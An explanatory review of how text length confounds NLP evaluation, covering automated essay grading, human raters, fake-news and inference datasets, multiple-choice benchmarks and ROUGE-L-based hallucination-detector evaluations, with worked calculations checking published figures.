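Research on automated essay grading mostly uses essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which American students in grades 7 to 10 wrote for eight prompts. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) calculated the Pearson correlation between length and human score for each prompt and found an average of 0.702. For a set of essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), the average was 0.591.

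The usual score for an automatic grader on ASAP is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that get grade $i$ from the machine and grade $j$ from the human, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the same grades were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random pairing gives 0.

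The correlation of 0.702 is enough for a rough estimate of how a length baseline would score. With $m$ for the machine's grades and $h$ for the human ones, kappa can also be written as

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(m,h)}{\mathrm{var}(m)+\mathrm{var}(h)+(\bar m-\bar h)^2}$$

If the baseline rescales the lengths to have the same mean and spread as the human grades, kappa equals the Pearson correlation $r$. On ASAP, that gives a kappa of about 0.70, or somewhat less after rounding to whole grades. An ordinary regression of grade on length would give a lower kappa of $2r^2/(1+r^2)$, or about 0.66, because its predictions bunch around the average.

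In Jeon and Strube's comparison, a 2015 system with hand-designed linguistic features has a kappa, or agreement with human graders, of 0.705, and XLNet, a transformer similar to BERT that accepts texts of any length, has 0.766. Length alone would reach an estimated nine-tenths of XLNet's kappa.

Jeon and Strube wanted to know whether neural graders benefit from the correlation between length and grade. Many of these graders produce one vector per token and average the vectors to represent the essay. Averaging removes much of the information about length, because it divides the sum by the essay's own number of tokens, $L$. They divided instead by $\bar L$, the average length of essays on the same prompt:

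$$v = \frac{1}{\bar L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t = \frac{L}{\bar L}\times\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$. An essay of half the average length now gets a vector half as large as before, which makes its length easy to detect.

With a simple recurrent network, this change raised kappa on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the 0.764 of the best more complicated neural grader in Jeon and Strube's comparison. On the TOEFL essays, where length is less closely related to the grade, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.2% to 64.0%. Jeon and Strube concluded that earlier neural graders might also owe some of their success on ASAP to length.

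The results for individual prompts weaken this conclusion. About 70% of the total gain comes from prompt 8, where kappa rose from 0.536 to 0.706. The average gain on the other seven prompts is about 0.01. Prompt 8 is also where Jeon and Strube found a rather low correlation between length and grade. If the network had improved by exploiting that correlation, the gain should have been larger on the other prompts.

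The same change made almost no difference for XLNet. Kappa went from 0.766 to 0.767 on ASAP, and accuracy went from 71.9% to 71.8% on TOEFL. XLNet may already have been able to infer an essay's length from its input, or length may not have improved its predictions. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it does not show that a fine-tuned XLNet relies on length to grade essays.

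Their remedy was to give the grader more information about content. They sorted the training essays into low, middle and high grades and calculated how often each word occurs in each group. For a new essay, they then measured how far its own word frequencies $q$ are from those of each group, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$KL(p, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The grader took these three numbers as input along with the essay's vector. With them, XLNet reached 0.786 on ASAP, about the same as the best earlier system, and 72.8% on TOEFL. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the grader relied less on length, because the divergence itself depends on length. A short essay lacks many of the words common in each group, and every missing word makes $q(x)$ small and the divergence large.

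*Beyond Essay Length* (2004) found a clearer case of a grader that predicted human scores little better than length alone. It tested e-rater, an automatic grader long used by ETS, the company behind TOEFL. An early version explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what essay length already predicted, but a later one explained significantly more. Neither result shows whether the human graders were right to give longer essays higher scores.

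### Whether length reflects quality or sways the raters

Length is a crude but fair indicator of quality if longer texts get higher ratings because they contain more reasons and evidence. But if raters take length itself as a sign of quality, padding a text would raise its score. The same uncertainty arises when people choose between two chatbot answers.

Crowd workers on UKPConvArg usually explained their choice by saying that the winning argument had more detail, which favours the first explanation. But they were required to give a reason, and a worker who was merely impressed by a longer text could easily have written "more details" too.

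Ratings of separate aspects of quality are more informative. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of primary-school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of content but only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling. If length simply made raters more generous, the language ratings should have risen too. But a rater can count spelling mistakes, which leaves little room for a general impression to affect the score.

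Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, found a weaker version of this pattern in 304 arguments from the UKPConvArg collection. Three experts had scored each argument from 1 to 3 on 15 aspects of quality. Wachsmuth and Werner predicted the average scores from various features, including length features such as counts of units from characters to paragraphs and the ratios between these counts. For overall quality, predictions from the length features alone had an average error of 0.36, compared with 0.37 for all the features together and 0.45 for always guessing the mean. Fine-tuned BERT did poorly, possibly because there were so few texts.

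The length features helped most in predicting whether an argument's premises were sufficient for its conclusion, where they cut the error from 0.39 to 0.30. They cut the error for clarity only from 0.40 to 0.38. This difference would make sense if length reflects content, because an argument needs space to give sufficient premises but not to be clear. The difference is weak evidence for that explanation, though, because no set of features predicted clarity well. Wachsmuth and Werner thought the success of the length features cast doubt on the validity of the experts' scores.

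Another approach holds the writer's ability constant. Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed 2,389 essays by German and Swiss secondary-school students, who had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained raters at ETS scored the essays from 0 to 5. The students' English proficiency was measured by their grades, reading and listening tests, and confidence in their own writing. Proficiency and background factors such as gender together explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%.

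Some of those extra 24 percentage points could be bias, but they could also reflect abilities that the proficiency measures missed. A student who is good at constructing an argument, for instance, may write more and deserve a higher score without having better English. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their proficiency measure was incomplete.

They therefore ran an experiment as well. They selected 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones were equally common at each of three expert scores. In this selection, length no longer predicted the expert score. Each of 84 trainee teachers then rated nine of the essays on the same scale. Their average ratings were:

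| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave longer essays lower ratings overall, especially among the weakest essays. They may have penalised length, perhaps because a longer text in a foreign language usually contains more mistakes. But the same result would appear if the trainees ignored length and the experts rewarded it. A long essay that the experts gave a 2 partly for its length would be worse than a short essay that got a 2 without that help, so an unbiased reader would rate it lower.

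Fleckenstein and colleagues think it more plausible that the trainees undervalued length, since the experts had far more training. But they also cite two studies in which the correlation between length and score was slightly stronger for experienced raters than for novices, so training does not seem to remove the effect. The selected essays were also unusual, since only 15 of the 1,308 available essays were long with a score of 2, and only 22 were short with a score of 4.

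The best evidence that people use length as a cue comes from psychology experiments in which people judged whether a fact about some categories also applied to another. They found longer arguments stronger when the arguments were logically invalid but weaker when they were valid, even though a valid argument remains valid at any length. Warning people not to use length made no difference, which suggests that telling raters to disregard it may not be enough. However, these arguments were much simpler than a debate post or an essay, and additional premises can be a good reason to find an invalid argument more plausible.

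Editing can also separate length from quality. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve student essays and other argumentative texts. The models generally shortened them, by roughly 5% to 37% on average, mostly by merging sentences, but a collection of very short texts grew by about 40%. Language models rated the edited texts as more persuasive and coherent overall, though human raters might not have scored the shorter versions higher. If these ratings are right, many of the original essays contained unnecessary words, and a length baseline would have scored them higher for those words.

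## Length differences between classes in fake news, inference and multiple-choice datasets

A longer essay may deserve a better grade, but there is no similar reason for length to matter to whether a news report is true, whether one sentence follows from another, or which multiple-choice option is correct. If length predicts these labels, it is usually because of how people collected or wrote the texts.

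### Fake news in Urdu

*Ax-to-Grind Urdu* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 10,083 Urdu news items, about half of them fake. The fake items average 117 words and the real ones 35. The real items come from the websites of newspapers and broadcasters such as Jang and BBC Urdu. The fake ones come from other websites, including the fact-checking site Vishvas News, and from crowdsourcing, and some are captions of false pictures and videos. Journalists checked the labels and agreed closely, but this does not remove differences between the sources.

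Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, attributes the length gap in Ax-to-Grind to real breaking news being brief agency copy, while misinformation sites publish longer opinion pieces. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on 100 languages including Urdu, on 80% of the dataset and got an F1 of 0.929 on the rest. The model was then tested on a second corpus, Notri-Fact, which has 6,711 fake and 6,677 real articles, with both classes averaging 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) as fake. A model trained on Notri-Fact scored 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind.

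Haroon concludes that the first model learned to treat long articles as fake. Every Notri-Fact article is long by the standards of Ax-to-Grind, so the model treated them all as fake. Training on Notri-Fact, where length doesn't help, forced the second model to learn from content, and some of what it learned carried over. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

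### The reported macro F1 of 0.005

Haroon gives the first model's score on Notri-Fact as a macro F1 of 0.005, which the paper's own counts rule out. Let $x$ be the number of articles that the model correctly called real. The counts are then:

| | Called fake | Called real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | $6673 + x$ | $38 - x$ | 6,711 |
| Real | $6677 - x$ | $x$ | 6,677 |
| Total | 13,350 | 38 | 13,388 |

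In counts, the F1 of a class is twice the correct predictions, divided by the texts given that label plus the texts in the class. So

$$F1_{\text{fake}} = \frac{2(6673 + x)}{13350 + 6711}, \qquad F1_{\text{real}} = \frac{2x}{38 + 6677}$$

Since $x$ is between 0 and 38, the F1 is between 0.665 and 0.669 for fake articles and between 0 and 0.011 for real articles. The macro F1, their average, is therefore between 0.333 and 0.340.

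The accuracy that Haroon reports, 0.501, narrows $x$ to between 14 and 20. With $x = 17$, the F1 for real articles is 0.0051 and the macro F1 is 0.336. The published 0.005 therefore fits the F1 of the real class alone. (The published precision of 0.250 fits neither, because it would require all 38 articles called real to be fake.)

The same problem affects an English result in the paper, where the macro F1 is given as 0.006 and the accuracy as 0.500 on 10,000 fake and 10,000 real articles. With two classes of equal size, if the accuracy is 0.5, the macro F1 must be at least one third.

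The corrected score of 0.34 is still poor, about what a constant prediction would get, but the correction weakens Haroon's argument. Haroon treats 0.005 as far below the score of an ordinary failure to generalise, and therefore as a sign that the model had learned a single rule unrelated to meaning. A score of 0.34 shows only that the model gave nearly every article the same label, which could have many causes.

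### Whether length explains the collapse

Haroon reports no length-only classifier, so it is unclear how well length separates the classes in Ax-to-Grind. Fake items average 117 words and real ones 35, but a minority of very long fake articles could account for most of that gap. Over the whole dataset, the mean length is 96 tokens and the median is 39, and the longest tenth of items must contain at least two fifths of all tokens.

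Suppose four fifths of the fake items had the same spread of lengths as the real ones, and the remaining fifth averaged about 445 words. The class averages would still be 117 words for fake items and 35 for real ones. If all of those long articles were longer than any real item, the AUROC of length would be $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which is far too low to explain an F1 of 0.929. The true AUROC could be much higher, and measuring it with a length baseline would take minutes.

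Haroon ran one test of length within Ax-to-Grind, training and testing a model on articles cut to 50 words. F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.922, a difference of about 14 of the 2,017 test articles, with one run per condition. Haroon concludes that length inflates the score only slightly, but still holds that the original model used length.

The test can't show either. Real items average 35 words before the cut, so many are well under 50, while all of the long fake articles end up at exactly 50. Fake items are almost certainly still longer on average, although the paper gives no class lengths after the cut. A model would lose little from the cut whether it ignored length or could still use the remaining gap. Haroon also didn't use Notri-Fact, where the collapse occurred, to test the model trained on shortened articles.

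The two corpora also differ in more than length. The most frequent words in Ax-to-Grind are political, such as "Pakistan", "Trump" and "president", while those in Notri-Fact include "team", "runs", "match" and "film". Each Notri-Fact text combines a headline with the article's body, whereas a typical real item in Ax-to-Grind is only a sentence or two. The model may have learned to label text real when it has the clipped style of a news flash. Few full-length articles have that style, so this rule would also label almost all of Notri-Fact fake.

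Haroon's experiments on other datasets fit the length explanation poorly:

- A model trained on WELFake, a collection of English news, also collapsed when tested on another English corpus. Fake articles in WELFake average 893 words and real ones 679, but the model read only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 175 words. Most articles of both classes would have reached it at the same length.
- Haroon attributes a third collapse, from ironic tweets to sarcastic forum posts, to the posts being 3.5 times as long. But the ironic and non-ironic tweets have almost the same average length (13.8 and 13.7 words), so training gave the model no reason to link length to the label. The paper also contradicts itself on this experiment, reporting a score in one place and a technical error that prevented completion in another.
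- In the reverse direction, the forum posts do have a length gap, with 56 words for ordinary posts and 42 for sarcastic ones. A model trained on them still scored 0.642 on the tweets.

Length may well have contributed to the Urdu collapse, but Haroon's experiments do not establish it as the cause. Test sets that reverse the usual link between length and label would give more direct evidence.

### A fake news corpus where length is a weak cue

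ISOT, the English corpus on which the WELFake model collapsed, is one of the most widely used in fake news research. It contains 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026) audited it in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* to find out why models score so highly on it.

Real articles average 396 tokens and fake ones 437, but Verma describes length as a weak cue because the two distributions overlap so much. Length reveals the label only for very short articles. Of those with bodies of under 50 characters, 835 are fake and one is real.

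Other artefacts predict the labels far better than length does. Each article has a subject field, and no subject occurs in both classes, so a classifier that uses only this field has an F1 of 1.000. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also contains thousands of duplicates, and with an ordinary random split, about 19% of the test articles occur word for word in the training data.

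Removing all three artefacts lowered the F1 of a logistic regression on word frequencies only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 most informative words, which include "said", "video", "image" and the days of the week, and F1 was still 0.926. Most of these words reflect the house style of a news agency or a website. The high scores did not depend on length, because Verma also scaled every article's word-frequency vector to the same size, which removes most of the effect of length.

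The audit also shows that a model can give most articles the same label even when the classes in its training data don't differ much in length. Verma trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on articles about some subjects and tested it on articles about others. The model caught almost every fake article, but its precision was only 0.15. Only 12% of the test articles were fake, so it must have labelled about 80% of the test set as fake.

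Its AUROC was still 0.965, so it still ranked fake articles above real ones, and its main fault was a badly placed threshold. The same could be true of the Urdu model. Haroon reports only scores that depend on the threshold, so a model that still ranked Notri-Fact fairly well would look the same as one that had learned only length.

Models trained on ISOT had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 on LIAR, a set of short political statements with truth ratings. Verma takes this as decisive evidence that the models had not learned to judge truth. But LIAR statements average 18 tokens and ISOT articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

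### Partial-input baselines in inference datasets

Researchers had found similar problems in natural language inference several years earlier. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). To build SNLI, a standard dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each class.

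A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of the input a task requires. For inference, that part is usually the hypothesis without the premise. The correct answer depends on both sentences, so any score above chance must come from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. A length baseline is an extreme case that uses only the length of the text.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. Length was one of the patterns that differed between classes. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed.

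Length is thus a useful feature but not a strong one. Even for the longest and shortest hypotheses, a guess based on length is right only about half the time, and it must do worse for hypotheses of medium length. A length baseline would probably score below 50% on SNLI, so most of the 67% accuracy must come from the words.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that many workers wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, an easy way to make a shorter sentence that is still true. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. This supports the explanation, but 8.8% is too small a share to account for the whole difference in length. The length pattern was weaker in MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres.

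They also split the test data by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got the answer right. An inference model that saw both sentences scored 92.4% on the SNLI examples the classifier got right and 69.4% on those it got wrong. The gap suggests that this model also relied on patterns in the hypotheses, but the second group may simply be harder.

Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten inference datasets in 2018. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), the classifiers did better on six of them than a constant guess of the most common class. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models instead of crowd workers. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did better on those of other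 models than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited SNLI, MultiNLI and other datasets using a logistic regression with six surface features, including word count, negation and hedging. The regression's AUROC was 0.591 on SNLI and 0.641 on MultiNLI.

A text-length baseline scored 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can distinguish correct answers from made-up ones. The score is high because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval and so has the same length gap in those examples.

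### Picking the longest option

Students have long known that the longest option in a multiple-choice question is often the right one. A correct answer may be longer because it needs qualifications to be strictly true. Always choosing the longest option is a baseline that requires no training, and it can be compared with random guessing, which on average scores one divided by the number of options.

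The accuracy of choosing the longest option varies a great deal between datasets. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this rule on 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Choosing the option with the most characters was right 27.8% of the time, and choosing the one with the most words was right 30.1%, compared with 25% for chance. The correct option is on average only 2.6 characters longer than a wrong one. Part of the word-count rule's lead may come from ties, which are common with word counts. The correct answer is option A in 28.9% of the questions, so breaking ties in favour of the first option would raise the score.

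The rule does much better on two other four-option tests. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer was correct in 42% of questions in WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that in its first version, the correct answer was longer than every other option in more than 55% of questions. The last column of the table shows the rule's gain over chance as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

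| Test | Longest option correct | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian judges' exam | 27.8% | 4% |
| WMDP-bio | 42% | 23% |
| FormationEval, first version | over 55% | over 40% |
| FormationEval, after editing | 43.2% | 24% |

FormationEval lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the accuracy of always choosing the longest option to 43.2%. With four options per question, that is still 18 percentage points above chance. The paper notes that a length-based strategy would now fail more often than it succeeds, but the right comparison is with random guessing, which fails 75% of the time.

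*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) found that choosing the longest answer did about as well as random guessing on its commonsense benchmarks.

Options can reveal the correct answer even when a length rule performs poorly. In Ovcharov's exam, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3% of the time when it saw only the options. Ovcharov removed the questions that it could usually guess, but a stronger model, GPT-5.6, still answered 51.5% of the remaining ones correctly from the options alone. The likely reason is that the correct option is often the only one that reads like real law. On LEXam, another legal exam, models that saw only the options did no better than chance. Its options have no legal content of their own because they only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii".

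Researchers disagree about whether a model that succeeds without the question has found a flaw in the test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that reasoning models sometimes work out the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) treats this as less of a problem than a superficial cue, because the model then answers the question as intended. The longest-option rule cannot reconstruct a question, so this defence does not apply to it. If the rule beats chance by more than sampling error, the test contains a length cue.

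One experiment suggests that models use the length or specificity of an option as a cue. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 306 medical questions with images in which the correct option was clearly the longest or most specific, and had a language model edit the options to reduce the difference while keeping the same correct answer. Across 17 model configurations, average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often.

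However, a longer wrong option can also be more convincing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may have changed the options' plausibility or difficulty as well as their length, so some of the 6.6 points may not be due to length.

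## Length when correctness labels come from automatic metrics

In Ax-to-Grind and SNLI, length differs between classes because of how people collected or wrote the texts. Length can also predict labels when the program that assigns them is sensitive to length. This problem is common in research on hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce.

A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be higher if the answer is wrong. To test a detector, researchers generate thousands of answers, label each one correct or wrong, and calculate AUROC (here, the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one). Few teams can check so many answers by hand, so a program usually assigns the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

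### How ROUGE-L penalises long answers

Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, a metric designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, ignoring any words in between. If this series has $k$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, then precision is $k/n$, recall is $k/m$, and

$$F1 = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

An answer counts as wrong if its F1 is below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

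*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813". The last answer in the table is the model's, and the shorter ones are added for comparison.

| Answer | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| It was published in 1813 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
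| It was first published in 1813 | 6 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 12 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 |

All four answers give the right year, but with a threshold of 0.3, adding the word "first" changes the label from correct to incorrect. If the reference has length $m$ and the answer has length $n$, an answer that contains the whole reference has an F1 of $2m/(m+n)$, the highest score possible at that length. An answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference therefore fails at 0.3 whatever it contains. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is three times the length of the reference.

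Short answers can have the opposite problem, where a wrong answer is marked correct. In another of the paper's examples, a model answers "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5, which is above the 0.3 threshold for a correct answer.

The effect on a whole dataset can be large. *The Illusion of Progress* also labelled answers using GPT-4o-mini as a judge model, which reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the judge accepted 39.0% of Mistral-7B's answers, but only 7.8% passed ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L therefore rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted.

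The mismatch between an automatic metric and the judge depends on how the model writes as well as on the metric. When five sample questions with very short answers came before each NQ-Open question, ROUGE-L marked 28.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correct and the judge marked 29.2% correct. The samples probably led the model to write answers about as long as the references.

### When label errors favour a detector

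Every labelling method makes mistakes, but many of these mistakes don't distort a comparison of detectors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) works out which ones do. Let $A$ be a detector's AUROC with perfect labels, $p$ the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong.

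AUROC compares pairs of one answer labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Suppose that the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score:

- In a share $pq$ of the pairs, both labels are right, and the detector orders the pair as the labels do with probability $A$.
- In a share $(1-p)(1-q)$, both labels are wrong, and the probability is $1-A$.
- In all other pairs, the two answers are really both correct or both wrong, and the probability is one half.

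Adding these up and simplifying gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (p+q-1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The factor $p+q-1$ is the same for every detector. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The scores are too low, but they still rank the detectors correctly if $p+q$ is more than 1 and there are enough answers to average out chance.

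The order can change if the labelling errors and the detector's score share a cause, such as length. Imagine 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong, with half of each group long and half short. Length has a true AUROC of 0.5 because it has no relation to correctness. If the metric marks all 25 long correct answers wrong, the answers labelled correct are 25 short ones, and those labelled wrong are 50 long and 25 short. Length orders two thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its measured AUROC is $0.67 + 0.33 \times 0.5 = 0.83$.

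By comparison, a detector that reads the content, ignores length, and has a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.70, because for this detector the errors are independent, with $p = 1$ and $q = 0.67$. The useless detector therefore scores 0.13 higher than the good one. Collecting more answers would not help, because the error is systematic.

Factors other than length could also affect both a detector's score and the correctness label. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could raise a detector's uncertainty score and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detector, since their errors could be related.

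### Detectors that follow length

Many detectors estimate how uncertain the model was about its answer. The simplest uses the probability that the model gave to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i$$

When a detector measures confidence by multiplying an answer's token probabilities, each added token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, because no probability is above 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. The detector therefore rates the longer answer as much less certain, although the model was equally confident about each token. If the labels are also biased against long answers, the detector will seem better than it is.

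Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens. It is $\exp(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_i)$, which is 1.11 for both answers. In practice, perplexity still correlates with length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation was 0.841 for Llama and −0.423 for Mistral.

The scores of more elaborate detectors can also correlate with length. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. It often uses the product above to calculate the probability of each answer. Its correlation with length was 0.436 for Llama and 0.631 for Mistral. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations differ between sampled answers, and its correlation with length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral.

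*The Illusion of Progress* takes such correlations as a sign that these methods may mainly detect length. A modest correlation is weak evidence for this, because wrong answers are often longer, so any good detector's scores will correlate somewhat with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) accounted for this by holding correctness fixed. The correlation between its confidence score and answer length then fell from about −0.14 to about −0.03 on one set of questions, but stayed near −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

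Eigenscore's correlations with length are too high to result only from the fact that both predict errors. With AUROCs of about 0.7, that alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

### Length baselines under different labels

Santilli and colleagues tested 8 uncertainty methods on 4 question-answering datasets with 4 models of about 7 billion parameters. They labelled the same answers with 7 correctness functions, which decide whether an answer is right. These included word-overlap metrics like ROUGE-L, metrics that compare vector representations of the texts, and judge models. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the correctness function. Length in tokens or characters was competitive under most of the overlap and vector metrics but came last under the judge models.

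To find out which labels to trust, four people checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judges that agreed with them best were a prompted language model with 72 billion parameters and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to decide whether one text supports another. Among answers on which all four people agreed, the ROUGE-L F1 score fell as answers got longer, while AlignScore separated correct from wrong answers at every length. Anyone with some human labels can check their own metric the same way. Its score should not depend on length among answers that people accept.

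ROUGE-L recall ignores precision, so it does not penalise extra words. It agreed with human judgements better than the F1 version did, but it would mark "1811, 1812 or 1813" as a correct answer to the question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Santilli and colleagues recommend using judge models and checking them against human judgements on each new task.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared established detectors with three length measures: the length of a single answer, and the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of ten answers sampled for the same question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. "Examples" means the prompt included the five sample questions with short answers. LN-Entropy is an uncertainty measure that averages over tokens and over sampled answers, and eRank estimates how many dimensions an answer's internal representations occupy.

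| Detector | Judge, examples: Llama | Judge, examples: Mistral | Judge, no examples: Llama | Judge, no examples: Mistral | ROUGE-L, no examples: Llama | ROUGE-L, no examples: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.679 |
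| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.638 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Length | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.908 |
| Mean length | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.864 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.556 |

With ROUGE-L labels and no examples, length alone beats every other detector for both models. With judge labels on the same answers, length's score drops from 0.790 to 0.643 for Llama and from 0.908 to 0.644 for Mistral. Semantic entropy hardly changes for Llama and drops by 0.07 for Mistral. A shared length bias would produce this pattern.

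(The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9% for perplexity, exaggerates the change. Perplexity went from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open, which is a fall of 31%. The paper divided the difference by the lower score.)

The paper also claims that length rivals sophisticated detectors even with judge labels, but this depends on the length measure and the model. With examples in the prompt, plain length averages 0.671 for Llama, about 0.10 below semantic entropy, while the spread of lengths scores 0.751, level with Eigenscore and LN-Entropy. For Mistral, the spread is the worst detector in the table, and mean length, at 0.713, beats everything except semantic entropy. Someone choosing one length measure in advance could not count on it to match the best detectors for both models.

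Mean length and spread are simpler than semantic entropy but save little computing time, because they also require ten extra answers per question. The spread may reflect agreement between the answers rather than their length, since a model that knows the answer will tend to repeat it in much the same words, which keeps the spread small.

Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic metric would not have solved the labelling problem. *The Illusion of Progress* tested four others against the judge's labels. Without examples in the prompt, all four had lower AUROCs than ROUGE-L for both models. With examples, only UniEval, a trained evaluation model, did better than ROUGE-L, and only for Llama (0.933 against 0.921).

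### Why the two studies disagree

Santilli and colleagues ranked length last under judge labels, while *The Illusion of Progress* calls it competitive under such labels. Part of the disagreement is only in the wording. For Llama with examples, plain length has the lowest AUROC in the table, which agrees with Santilli and colleagues' ranking. For Mistral, plain length beats perplexity by 0.06 with examples and 0.07 without. Santilli and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral, but their ranking is an average over four models and four datasets, which could hide an exception for one model. It also includes different methods, such as classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right.

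The prompts also differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", while *The Illusion of Progress* asked models to answer "as briefly as possible". A complete sentence usually repeats part of the question, so its length depends partly on the question's wording. When a model may answer in one word, extra words are more likely to be hedging or explanation. This could make length more informative in *The Illusion of Progress*, but neither study tested both prompts.

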